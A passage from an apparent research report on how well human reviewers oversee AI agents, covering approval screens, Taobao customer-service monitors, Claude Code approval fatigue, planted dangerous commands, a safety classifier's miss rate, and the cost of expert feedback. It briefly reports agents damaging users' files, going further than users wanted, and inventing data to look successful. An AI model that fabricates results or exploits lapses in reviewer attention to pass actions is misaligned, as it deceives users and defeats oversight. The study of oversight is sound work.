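| With a statement of the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 33.2 s | 43.0 |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The consequence statement may have helped further, but the evidence is uncertain. After adjusting for differences between tasks and participants, Hossain and colleagues estimate that it reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. They did not preregister their analysis. With each screen, participants approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on several earlier steps, so one sentence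 may be too little to explain a long chain of steps.

The extra refusals matter more in ordinary work, where far fewer than half of requests are violations. Suppose 10 of 1,000 requests are violations and people behave as they did in the study. With the consequence statement, they would catch about three more violations than with the short description. They would also refuse about 58 more legitimate requests and, at the median decision times, spend almost five more hours deciding. The consequence statement is worth using if each violation could leak a customer database, but not if it would only put a file in the wrong folder.

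### Human monitors at Taobao

These user studies ended with the reviewer's verdict, but a field experiment at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping platform, followed what happened after people stepped in. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 customer-service chats from August 2024. Alibaba randomly divided 647 workers into two groups. The 345 workers in the control group handled every chat themselves. The other 302 supervised an AI agent that answered standardised questions, which made up 5.8% of the chats, and they handled all other chats themselves.

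A human worker supervised each of the agent's chats and could take over at any point. Since workers had about three chats open at once, Alibaba also used two algorithms to monitor the agent. One looked for signs of frustration in the customer's messages, and the other for requests beyond the agent's abilities. When either raised an alarm, the worker took over and finished the chat, so the experiment measures takeovers and provides little evidence about short corrections.

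On standardised questions, chats with the agent and its supervisors were about 15% shorter than the control group's. (Wang and colleagues give 16.8%, a difference in logarithms, which is converted to an ordinary percentage here, as are the other percentages.) Customer ratings fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. The share of customers who came back with the same problem within a week did not change significantly.

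Across all chats, service was 3% faster, with no significant change in quality. The chats that supervisors handled without the agent became slightly shorter and their ratings rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the supervisors switched away from them less often.

The researchers then compared each of the agent's chats with a similar one that a worker in the control group had handled from the start:

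| What happened in the agent's chat | Share of chats | Duration | Customers who came back | Rating |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Algorithm flagged a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44% | +21% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm flagged frustration | 9% | +50% | +6 points | −0.93 |
| Worker took over before any alarm | 12% | +10% | −3 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| Nobody stepped in | 35% | −48% | No clear change | −0.86 |

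People could rescue a chat when the agent had reached its limits, though it took some extra time. They had much less success when the alarm was about a customer's frustration. Those alarms usually came late in the chat, and workers responded with about 11% fewer messages and less initiative than after a technical alarm. In the Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle*, co-author Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu explains that workers make less effort because they know how hard it is to win over a frustrated customer, though the experiment didn't measure their reasons.

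This comparison probably makes the rescues look worse than they were. The researchers randomized which workers had the agent, but not which chats became frustrating. They matched chats by how each one began, including the mood and urgency of the customer's first message. A customer who later set off the frustration alarm was by definition unhappy, while the matched customer in the control group may never have become unhappy. The same problem makes it hard to tell how much it would help to take over earlier. Workers who stepped in before an alarm got better results than those who responded to a frustration alarm, but they may have chosen chats that were easier to save.

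Chats in which nobody stepped in were about a third of the agent's chats, but they account for more than 60% of the drop in satisfaction ratings, by a rough calculation from the table. Customers in these chats did not come back more often, so the agent probably solved their problems about as well as people did. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked the way it communicated. Neither the alarms nor the supervisors caught this, and a company that measured only solved problems wouldn't have noticed it either. The agent dates from 2024, so a newer one might communicate better.

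### What approval rates can and can't tell

Coding agents ask for permission far more often than a customer-service agent needs human help. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users approve 97% of its permission requests, and 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an earlier approval rate of 93% and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

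Skipped or unclear approval requests contribute to real damage. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request showed a command but didn't make clear what it would do to the files, for example when the command ran a script whose contents the user couldn't see. Some reports involved both problems. Because all the reports involve damage, they don't show how often automatic approval leads to it.

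A high approval rate alone doesn't show that reviewers are careless, because it also depends on how many requests deserve approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A perfect reviewer refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A reviewer who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but catches only about one of the harmful ones.

Claude Code's users also reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, so they do object when they see something worth discussing. A plan offers more to disagree with than a single command, which may explain much of the difference. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep the work moving rather than trust in the agent.

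Turning on automatic approval can be a deliberate change in how people supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with about 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each action and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

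That is plausible, but people also have more occasions to interrupt an agent that no longer stops for approval. People supplied missing technical context or corrections in only 32% of interruptions, and 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Like approval rates, interruption rates don't count the errors nobody noticed.

### Planting known errors

The direct way to measure what reviewers miss is to insert errors and count how many they catch. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. During each session, the test replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm.

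Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% for testers who had already seen at least 50 requests. If reviewers caught and fixed 13.6% of errors in the four-segment example, the success rate would rise from 41% to 47%.

The decline during long sessions is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who saw many requests may have differed from the others in other ways. It also resembles automation bias, the tendency to rely on an automated system instead of checking for oneself. Hossain and colleagues' participants caught 45% of violations even with the plainest screen, but they had no other task, and half the requests were violations. Anthropic's testers were busy with a coding task and saw one dangerous command among many ordinary ones, which is much closer to how people normally use an agent. Differences in participants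 and errors between the two studies may also have affected the results.

Anthropic ran the test to justify replacing most human approvals with a classifier, a separate model that judges each risky action. The classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had refused only 6 of the 116 it let through, so having them review everything it allowed would have added very little.

This is a vendor's study of its own product, and it probably makes people look less careful than they are when their own work is at stake. Clearly dangerous commands are also easier for a classifier to recognise than actions that go further than the user wanted. An earlier version of the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases where an action went too far in this way. It also blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, but Anthropic gives no comparable false-alarm rate for the testers. The company still recommends that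 people review high-stakes production changes themselves. That advice makes sense if they pay more attention when the stakes are high, which the test didn't measure.

### Choices for a designer

For approval requests, the best-supported choice is to show the exact action with the user's original instruction and a log of the steps that led to it. Hossain and colleagues added the instruction and the log together, so we don't know how much each helped. *Let the Agent Do It?* also proposes showing whether the user could undo the action. This would help people pay more attention to a deletion than to an edit, but none of these experiments tested it. For finished answers, listing requirements and assumptions may save time, but it has not raised the detection rate.

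Reviewers who are shown more detail about each request need to receive fewer requests. In Hossain and colleagues' study, they took about twice as long with the fuller screens as with the plainest one, which is manageable for five requests a day but not for two hundred. A designer could let an automatic check approve routine actions and give people a full explanation of the rest. Anthropic tested automatic approval, but no experiment covered in this report compared many brief requests with a few detailed ones.

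There is even less evidence on who should review. At Taobao, every supervisor also handled ordinary chats. Wang and colleagues suggest that full-time supervisors might notice frustration sooner, but could lose touch with customers' problems and become worn out by angry customers. They did not test this. None of these studies compared experts in the agent's field with other reviewers, although an expert might have recognised the invented aquarium price or the wrong customer record in the bookkeeping task.

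A company can measure its reviewers' detection rate by planting errors, as long as it makes sure they can't cause damage and removes them afterwards. The errors should resemble the agent's real mistakes, including subtle ones. Fifty planted errors give only a rough estimate. If reviewers catch 25 of them, the true rate could plausibly be from 36% to 64%. If they catch 100 of 200, the range narrows to between 43% and 57%. But if only 2% of cases contain a planted error, collecting 200 takes 10,000 reviewed cases. Planting errors more often is quicker, but reviewers may start to expect them and do better than they would in normal work.

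The company should also count how often reviewers reject correct work and whether their fixes succeed.

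## How much short expert corrections raise success

A reviewer who notices an error can give the agent a short correction to improve its next attempt, repair the work herself, or do the rest of the task. A correction may take only a few sentences, while the other options can take hours, so companies would like corrections to be enough. Several studies report that many failed tasks succeed after short corrections, but few of them checked how often the agent would have succeeded on a second attempt without help.

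### Four kinds of help

A person's help can change what the agent knows, how it understands its failure, the work itself, or who does the work. In the bookkeeping task, the agent registered a private individual instead of the company Arcturus Digital. Any of these four kinds of help could have put it right:

| Kind of help | What it changes | In the bookkeeping task |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying context | What the agent knows | "Arcturus Digital is the client. Elena Vasquez is only its contact person." |
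| Diagnosing the fault | The agent's understanding of the error, or its method | "The form created a person, not a company. Delete the record and register the company before you enter any invoices." |
| Editing the work | The product | The bookkeeper corrects the customer record herself. |
| Taking over | Who does the work | The bookkeeper registers the company and enters the invoices. |

The first three are corrections. A takeover isn't, although some studies count it together with them.

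Context helps only if the agent lacks information. In many of the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues examined, the agent already had enough information, so one more fact might not have helped. A diagnosis takes more skill, because the reviewer has to trace the error to its cause. An edit can be the quickest fix, but it doesn't correct the assumption behind the error. If the bookkeeper corrected the record without explaining why, the agent could make the same mistake with the next client.

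### What researchers do when an agent gets stuck

Guo, Gui and colleagues (2026), in *Atria Dawn*, counted how often people gave each kind of help. Atria Dawn is a language model for research and engineering, and the 56 participants were people who worked on its development. They used agents for tasks such as building evaluations, running training experiments and collecting data. Afterwards, they recalled the most consequential difficulty in each task and how the work got past it. Of 769 task records, 588 contained both a difficulty and a response:

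| What got the task moving again | Share of tasks | Number of tasks |
|---|---:|---:|
| A person added context or clarified requirements | 35.2% | 207 |
| A person diagnosed the problem or changed the method | 34.7% | 204 |
| A person edited part of the work | 3.2% | 19 |
| A person arranged resources | 2.2% | 13 |
| A person took over | 0.7% | 4 |
| The agent recovered on its own | 23.0% | 135 |
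| Nothing, the difficulty remained | 1.0% | 6 |

The task counts are calculated from the published percentages, and the figure for resources is the total for human help minus the other kinds of help. People helped in 76.0% of the tasks, and in over 90% of those they supplied context or a diagnosis.

These records describe how experts help, but they can't show how much the help raised success. "Moved forward" doesn't mean the final result was right, and the tasks weren't compared with similar ones in which nobody helped. The question also biased the answers toward human help, because people probably remember a problem they had to solve better than one the agent fixed on its own, and the most consequential difficulty in a task is likely to be one the agent couldn't handle.

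Takeovers may have been rare partly because participants often could not realistically take over. For 151 of the 455 completed tasks, they said they could not have done their part of the work without AI. They also knew the project well and could supply context that an outside reviewer would not have had.

People made direct edits more often when revising the agent's output than when dealing with the main difficulty. Participants recorded what happened to 627 outputs, of which 354 needed substantial revision. The agent made the changes after human feedback in 75.4% of these cases, and a person edited the output directly in 19.2%, or about 68 cases. Editing a nearly finished report may be quicker than explaining the changes, while a stuck agent usually needs more information before it can continue.

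OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar reliance on people in the company's own research. In 2026 data, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Another AI agent judged whether each task had succeeded, and OpenAI excluded tasks with an uncertain outcome.

A successful task that involved human intervention did not necessarily need it. Researchers may intervene because the agent is about to fail, or because they have changed their minds or want the work done faster. If people had intervened equally often in failed tasks, the figure would not be evidence that intervening helps. The figure also doesn't distinguish between supplying a one-line fact and taking over the task. The Atria Dawn records do, and they suggest that most interventions are short, at least among people who develop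 AI models.

### Helping while the agent works

*CowPilot* (2025), an early example of software that lets people help an agent during a run, is a browser extension with two modes. The agent either carries out the whole web task alone or works on it with the person. The developers recommend working together on complex tasks where the agent is more likely to make mistakes.

Success in the shared mode is hard to interpret because the person may perform some of the steps. Suppose an agent completes 50% of tasks alone and 90% with a person's help. The 40-point gain comes entirely from corrections if the person only pointed out errors, but much of it comes from the person's own work if they finished the difficult tasks themselves. A study therefore needs to report how many steps people performed and who completed each task. The Magentic-UI experiment had this problem because the simulated users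 sometimes gave the final answer themselves.

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared people and AI agents on 16 tasks, such as checking attendance data, predicting stock prices and designing a company's web page. They recruited 48 freelancers through Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, and recorded three of them working on each task. The freelancers could use any software, including AI tools. The researchers also ran three agent systems on the same tasks, one of them with two different models.

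About a quarter of the human work involved AI. Workers who fitted AI into their own way of working were 24.3% faster, while those who used it to automate the work were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and debug the results. The workers chose whether and how to use AI, so differences between tasks or people may explain part of the gap. There were 48 recordings in total, so both percentages are probably based on only a few cases.

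The agents took at least 88% less time than the average worker and cost at least 90% less, but their work was worse, and some agents invented data to produce a plausible result. Wang and colleagues suggest giving agents the steps that a program can easily perform and leaving people the steps that agents do badly. Unlike correcting an agent after it fails, this division of labour depends on knowing in advance which steps the agent will get wrong. People who used AI to automate their work lost time when they had to find that out afterwards.

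### One round of feedback on finished work

The effect of feedback on finished work is easier to measure because there is a result before the correction and another after it. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 322 Upwork jobs that freelancers had been paid to complete. The jobs were simple, with a fixed price and a single deliverable stage, and included translating a web page, entering data and writing code. An earlier paper, *Towards Real-World Evaluation of Agentic Work in Freelance Marketplaces* (Terzolo, Yi and colleagues), had tried human feedback on writing jobs.

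For UpBench, expert freelancers wrote a rubric of 5 to 20 criteria for each job, such as "Must contain between 90-120 words". They labelled each criterion as critical, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. An agent completed a job only if its work met every critical and important criterion.

The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. They could read text attachments and save files, but they couldn't use the web. When a job failed, a freelancer marked each criterion as passed or failed and wrote comments. The agent then revised its earlier work using this feedback, and a freelancer graded the new version. One round of feedback had these effects:

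| Model | Completed alone | Completed after feedback | Gain in percentage points | Relative gain | Rescue rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 11.5 | 28.9% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 12.4 | 62.5% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 14.0 | 71.4% | 19.0% |

The rescue rate is the share of retried failures that succeeded after feedback. If P1 is the agent's success rate on the first attempt, then

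success after feedback = P1 + (1 − P1) × rescue rate

Suppose an agent completes 40 of 100 tasks alone and the rescue rate is 20%. Feedback then rescues 12 of the 60 failures, and the success rate rises from 40% to 52%.

The formula applies when every failed task gets another attempt, but in UpBench some did not. For Claude Sonnet 4, it gives 53.8% instead of the reported 51.2%. The published percentages imply that 194 jobs failed, about 159 of them got a second attempt, and 37 of those succeeded. If the jobs that were not retried were harder than average, retrying every failed job would have produced a lower rescue rate.

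The formula also holds only if someone notices every failure. UpBench's freelancers had a list of criteria to check, but reviewers in ordinary work often don't. If reviewers in the 40% example noticed 54% of the failures, about the same share as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' participants did, the gain would fall from 12 percentage points to about 6.5. Unnecessary corrections that spoil correct work would reduce it further, but UpBench doesn't measure this because only failed jobs got a second attempt.

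More rounds of feedback can help, but each has fewer failures left to rescue. If each round rescued 20% of the remaining failures, a second round would raise success from 52% to about 62%. The rate would probably fall, since jobs that still fail after feedback tend to be harder. Yi and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4 a second round and fitted a curve that levels off at 57% of jobs. They estimated three unknowns from only three data points, so the exact ceiling is unreliable, but the result doesn't support expecting steady gains with each round.

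Many failures concerned requirements that a reviewer can explain in a sentence. Rules about spreadsheet rows and columns made up 7.5% of all criteria and 9.4% of those the agents failed. Criteria about the structure and data of financial reports made up 3.4% of all criteria and 7.5% of the failed ones.

Explanations alone couldn't fix other failures. One of Upwork's published sample jobs requires a list of every bank on a website, and another requires the names and e-mail addresses of marketing managers at software companies. An agent without web access can't collect this information, however clear the feedback is. People Managing People's *What Your Agents Can’t Finish Without You* notes that the agent failed the marketing job both alone and with an expert's guidance. Giving the agent a browser might have fixed more of these failures than another round of feedback.

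### What "up to 70%" means

Upwork publishes these results as its Human+Agent Productivity Index. Rabinovich (2025) announced in *Upwork’s New Human+Agent Productivity Index Reveals Up to 70% Boost* that human collaboration had increased completion rates "by up to 70%". This is the relative gain for GPT-5, whose rate rose by 13.9 percentage points, from 19.6% to 33.5%.

Relative gains look largest for agents that start from a low success rate. Feedback corrected a greater share of Claude Sonnet 4's failures than of GPT-5's, but Claude's relative gain was only 29% because it had completed twice as many jobs without feedback. The gain in percentage points is more useful for deciding whether to pay for feedback, because it is the number of additional jobs completed per hundred.

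The index also reports results by type of work. Each cell below gives the completion rate for the agent alone and after one round of feedback:

| Type of work | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Web, mobile and software development | 68% → 84% | 58% → 74% | 53% → 63% |
| Data science and analytics | 64% → 93% | 57% → 57% | 50% → 57% |
| Engineering and architecture | 56% → 60% | 33% → 56% | 30% → 51% |
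| Writing | 51% → 61% | 4% → 16% | 14% → 31% |
| Accounting and consulting | 31% → 42% | 15% → 24% | 21% → 31% |
| Sales and marketing | 32% → 47% | 17% → 31% | 7% → 24% |
| Translation | 17% → 33% | 25% → 42% | 8% → 17% |
| Administrative support | 21% → 27% | 6% → 15% | 6% → 18% |

VentureBeat highlighted three of these results, one for each model: Claude's rise from 64% to 93% in data science, Gemini's from 17% to 31% in sales and marketing, and GPT-5's from 30% to 50% in engineering (51% in UpBench). Claude's gain is the largest, but it comes from only four jobs. Claude completed nine of the 14 data science jobs alone and 13 after feedback. Gemini did not improve in data science.

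The table gives little support for the article's claim that feedback helped particularly with creative work such as writing and translation. Averaged over the three models, the gain was 13 points for writing and 14 for translation, compared with 14 for software and 16 for engineering. The averages for all eight types of work lie between 9 and 16 points, and some are based on very few jobs.

The freelancers averaged about 20 minutes per round of feedback, according to VentureBeat. At a rescue rate of 20%, each rescued job takes about 100 minutes of expert time. People Managing People reports that guided runs took 14.5 minutes and unguided runs took 3.6 minutes. Those figures probably cover only the agent's working time, since 14.5 minutes is less than the average review alone.

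Upwork has a commercial interest in finding that agents do badly alone and much better with an expert, because it earns money when clients hire freelancers. All seven people who wrote the UpBench paper work there. But the company does disclose important limits. Rabinovich, its chief technology officer, says the index covers only simple jobs, which account for less than 6% of the value of work on the platform. The index also doesn't measure tone or style, so a client might reject work that it counts as complete.

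There is little sign of an update with newer models. In August 2026, Upwork's index page still described the first 322 jobs and said the company planned to expand them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) summarises an Upwork report on skills that repeats the index's general conclusion and adds that several rounds of human input help more than one. The summary mentions no new test results.

### Feedback or a second chance?

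UpBench's main weakness is that no agent retried the failed jobs without feedback. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore can't separate the benefit of feedback from a "second-chance" effect. A language model can produce different work each time it attempts a task, so some of the failed jobs might have succeeded on the next attempt even without feedback.

METR's results for GPT-5 allow a rough estimate of how often a second attempt succeeds without feedback. In one group of software tasks, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on each mixed task, then out of 60 tasks it would fail 30 on the first attempt (the 20 it never completes and 10 of the 20 mixed ones). A second attempt without feedback would succeed on five of those 30, or 17%.

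GPT-5's rescue rate with expert feedback in UpBench was 19%. The two sets of tasks are too different to compare directly, and the rate for plain retries would be lower if the agent's chances of success varied more across the mixed tasks. But the calculation shows that a second attempt alone could account for much of a rescue rate this size.

Experiments with automated feedback confirm that plain retries are hard to beat. *VRL-Bench* (2026) tested three models on browser tasks and simulated shopping tasks, allowing up to six attempts at each task. The agents either retried with no memory of earlier attempts or used one of three methods for learning from their failures through written notes. With plain retries, the models eventually solved between 82.5% and 87.3% of the browser tasks and between 39% and 50% of the shopping tasks.

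None of the three methods beat plain retries in all six combinations of model and task type. The best one did so in five, but in the sixth it solved 45% of tasks while plain retries solved 50%. An expert can notice things an agent misses in its own work, so human feedback may do much better than these notes. But a study of expert feedback still has to measure plain retries, because they can solve a large share of tasks.

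A good test would also check whether the content of the feedback matters. *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents* (2026) does this for agents that write programs to control robots. It keeps the model, task, settings and number of retries the same, and compares retries with feedback on the agent's own failure to retries with no feedback and retries with feedback from a different failed attempt. If the unrelated feedback helps just as much, the gain comes from something other than the diagnosis, such as a longer prompt or a general reminder to be careful.

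UpBench could have used the same controls with little extra expert time, since freelancers would only have had to grade the additional work. Yi and colleagues already had the failed jobs and the comments, so they could have had each agent retry the jobs once without comments and once with comments from a similar job. About 200 failed jobs per condition would usually be enough to distinguish a rescue rate of 20% from one of 10%, and the study had between about 159 and 237 retried jobs for each model.

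One small experiment with a current model included a matched control. In *AgentRoboCritic* (2026), GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot that was supposed to water a plant. After a failed attempt, the researchers ran two new attempts from the same starting position. In both, they told the model that it had failed and reminded it of three things it had tried to do. In one, they also gave it a critic's assessment of those actions, which pointed out that the nozzle still faced away from the plant. That attempt succeeded. In the other, the robot pulled the trigger while the bottle pointed in the wrong direction.

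We would expect this result if a diagnosis helps more than a second attempt alone would. But it comes from a single pair of attempts, and a language model's results can vary even under identical conditions. The researchers would need many such pairs to estimate how often the critique changes the outcome.

### Who wrote the criteria and graded the work

In UpBench, the same freelancers seem to have written the criteria, given the feedback and graded the revised work. Upwork's index page says the freelancers who evaluated each job did all three. In the UpBench paper's procedure, the same evaluator also gives feedback and grades the next attempt. However, the paper says that experts took part in "one or more stages" and mentions cross-review, so different people may have done different tasks on some jobs.

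Having the same person give the feedback and grade the revision makes sense if the aim is to satisfy that person. A manager who asks for changes to a report usually also decides whether the new version is acceptable. It's less suitable for measuring quality, because the agent learns from the feedback exactly what the grader wants, and a grader who knows that the agent followed her advice may be more generous the second time.

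Some of the published criteria would also have been hard to guess. In one sample job, a client wanted a medical blog post and promised to provide the topic and keywords later, but the rubric specifies the title, "3 Causes of Obesity That Go Beyond How Much You Eat", and a doctor the post should name. Unless the attachments contained these details, an agent could meet the criteria only if it saw the rubric or got the details from feedback.

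UpBench is unclear about when the agents saw the rubric. The written procedure includes it from the first attempt, but the account of the agent's inputs mentions only the job description, the attachments and any earlier submissions. If the agents learned the criteria through feedback, part of the gain came from revealing requirements they could have had at the start. A company could get that part of the gain more cheaply by writing better instructions.

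Grading errors can also make feedback look more effective than it is. Suppose a job has ten required criteria, and the grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that the work has met. About 18% of fully correct submissions would then fail. If the grader's errors were independent each time, most of these submissions would pass when graded again, even if the agent changed nothing. Yi and colleagues did not measure how often two graders agree, so the size of this effect is unknown. Using a grader who didn't know which version had received feedback would remove the risk of favouritism. Grading some unchanged work twice would show how many failed jobs passed after feedback only because of grading errors.

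### Whether the gain holds for 2026 models

Better agents leave fewer failures to correct. If an agent completes 80% of tasks alone and feedback fixes 20% of the failures, the success rate rises by only four percentage points. Feedback would have to fix 60% of the failures to raise it by 12 points.

A newer model might have a higher rescue rate because it follows instructions better, or a lower one because the tasks it still fails are likely to be harder. UpBench's results don't show which effect is stronger. Claude Sonnet 4 had both the highest success rate and the highest rescue rate, but the differences between the rescue rates are small enough to be due to chance. Each model also retried a different set of failures, and *EvoLink-Bench* (2026) warns against ranking agents by their gains from retries for this reason.

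EvoLink-Bench also has results for more recent models. Agents could submit a solution up to three times and received feedback after a failure, though not from human experts. Running on DeepSeek V4 Flash, the agent system Prime Agent passed 57.7% of tasks on the first submission and another 3.7 percentage points on later ones. With GLM-5.3, the figures were 62.0% and 4.1 points. In both cases, later submissions fixed about a tenth of the initial failures.

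Recovery was low partly because some agents stopped early. In 28.9% of the runs with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 24.6% of those with GLM-5.3, the agent failed without using all three submissions. A person who told it to continue might have raised success without adding information about the task. This is another reason to compare expert feedback with an instruction to try again.

How much a second attempt helps also depends on what went wrong in the first. *RoboARCade* (2026) tracked retries by four 2026 models, including GPT-6 Astra, on robot control tasks. If the model took the right approach but was imprecise, its next attempt succeeded in 9% to 37% of cases, depending on the model and how it received information. If the approach was wrong, the next attempt succeeded in 2% to 26% of cases and used a wrong approach again in 38% to 76%. If the model chose the wrong object, the next attempt never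 succeeded, but this was rare.

These figures come from short physical tasks, but the pattern resembles the failed runs that Wang, Wen and colleagues studied, in which agents made new plans but kept the false belief that caused the error. An expert's comments probably improve most on a plain retry when the agent has misunderstood the task, because it is then more likely to need a diagnosis than an agent that nearly succeeded, which may need only another attempt. None of these studies has tested this with human experts.

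A company can run the missing comparison between expert comments and plain retries on its own cases. For a random half of the failed tasks, the agent would try again knowing only that its first attempt failed. For the other half, it would also get an expert's comments. Someone who doesn't know which group a task belongs to would grade the results. If plain retries succeed almost as often and a program can recognise failures, the agent should retry first, and the expert should see only the tasks that fail twice. Plain retries are less attractive if a person has to judge every result, because each retry needs another review.

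## Whether the oversight is worth its cost

Correcting an agent can fix failed tasks and still take an expert more time than it saves. She has to read every result, explain what is wrong with the bad ones, read the revised versions and redo whatever still fails. If the agent fails often and corrections rarely help, she would have finished sooner by doing the work herself.

### The full account

Earlier calculations covered parts of this cost. The READY study compared the cost of reviews at a given reliability target, and the fixed-interval model counted checks and repeated steps. To decide whether to use an agent at all, a company has to add up six things:

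- the cost of running the agent
- the time to review its results
- the time to correct the wrong ones
- the time to redo tasks that corrections don't rescue
- the delay while work waits for a person
- the loss from errors that nobody notices

Suppose for now that reviewers never make mistakes and that the agent gets one correction per failed task. The expert's average time per task is then

E = R + (1 − a)(K + R) + (1 − a)(1 − r)H

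where a is the autonomous success rate and r is the rescue rate. R is the time for a review, K the time for a correction, and H the time the expert needs to do the task alone. She reviews every result once. Each failure takes a correction and a second review, and she redoes the tasks that still fail.

Suppose an expert working alone needs 120 minutes per task, while a review takes 15 minutes and a correction takes 20. The agent succeeds on 60% of tasks, and corrections fix half of the failures. For 100 tasks, the first reviews take 1,500 minutes, the 40 corrections and second reviews take 1,400, and redoing the remaining 20 tasks takes 2,400. The expert therefore spends an average of 53 minutes per task, less than half the time needed to work alone.

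If the agent succeeds on only 10% of tasks and corrections rescue only 10% of the failures, the average rises to about 144 minutes per task, which is longer than the expert would take without the agent. She spends 47 minutes per task on reviews and corrections and still has to do 81 of the 100 tasks herself.

A correction and its second review take 35 minutes and save 120 if they work, so they are worth trying only if the rescue rate is above 29%. UpBench's rates of 18% to 23% would be too low here, so the expert should redo those failures straight away. Without corrections, the agent saves time if it succeeds on more than 12.5% of tasks (15/120). With a rescue rate of 50%, even an agent that never succeeded on its own would reduce the average time per task from 120 minutes to 110.

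Whether to check the work at all depends on what an unnoticed error costs. Take the agent with 60% success again, and suppose an automated verifier flags 80% of its wrong results and 20% of its right ones. The expert reviews only the flagged results and handles the failures among them as before. The company uses everything else unread. Leaving out computing costs and waiting, the four options have these average costs per task, in minutes, with the cheapest in bold:

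| Option | Expert's time | Wrong results left | Total if a wrong result costs 1 hour | Total at 2.5 hours | Total at 10 hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Agent alone | 0 | 40% | **24** | 60 | 240 |
| Agent with automated verifier | 37 | 8% | 42 | **49** | 85 |
| Agent with human checks | 53 | 0% | 53 | 53 | **53** |
| Expert alone | 120 | 0% | 120 | 120 | 120 |

Using the agent alone takes the least time overall if each error wastes less than about 116 minutes. Having a human check everything is fastest if each error wastes more than 200 minutes, and using the verifier is fastest in between. In the second example, where the agent is weak, having the expert do the work alone would be best if errors wasted a lot of time. All this assumes that the expert never makes mistakes, which is optimistic.

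Reviewers who miss errors look cheaper if a company counts only their time. Suppose a reviewer notices 54% of wrong results on the first reading, as participants did in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' third study, and all of them on the second. Her average time is 36 minutes, compared with 53 if she noticed every error, because she has fewer failures to deal with. But 18% of the results are still wrong. If each of those costs the company more than about 95 minutes of her time would, it loses more than it saves.

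### Trying the agent before doing the work

OpenAI has made a similar calculation with measured review times. In *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) had professionals from 44 occupations write tasks based on their own work. Other experts then did blind comparisons of the models' results with a human expert's. For the 220 public tasks, the experts reported needing an average of 404 minutes to complete each task, worth $361 at median wages. Reviewing a model's result took 109 minutes, or $86.

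In the simplest strategy, an expert runs the model once and reviews the result. If it isn't better than a human expert's work, she does the whole task herself. With M for the model's working time and w for the share of comparisons it wins, the average time is

T = M + R + (1 − w)H

GPT-5 won 39.0% of comparisons and needed about 4.5 minutes per task. The average is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes, which makes the expert 1.12 times as fast as she would be alone. If she instead keeps trying until she gets a good result, the average is (M + R)/w, or 291 minutes. The table shows how much faster and cheaper each strategy is than the expert alone, with values below 1 meaning slower or more expensive:

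| Model | Comparisons won | Speed, one try | Speed, repeated tries | Savings, one try | Savings, repeated tries |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87× | 0.46× | 0.90× | 0.53× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02× | 1.06× | 1.06× | 1.22× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08× | 1.28× | 1.13× | 1.47× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12× | 1.39× | 1.18× | 1.63× |

If no work had to be reviewed or redone, GPT-5 would be 90 times as fast as the expert. GPT-4o takes about a minute per task, but using it can still slow the expert down. Under either strategy, a model has to win about 28% of comparisons to save time, because a review takes a little over a quarter as long as the task.

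The figures for repeated tries are probably too favourable because they apply the average win rate to every task. A model may win easily on some tasks and have no chance on others, where the expert would keep reviewing failures until she gave up. On the other hand, Patwardhan and colleagues point out that experts would improve their instructions after each failure and get faster at reviewing.

The expert's standard for accepting results makes a bigger difference. When other experts rated the GPT-5 results that had lost, only about 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic". The most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". If the expert rejected only the bad and catastrophic results, she would redo at most about 18% of tasks. By this rough calculation, letting GPT-5 try each task once would make her more than twice as fast.

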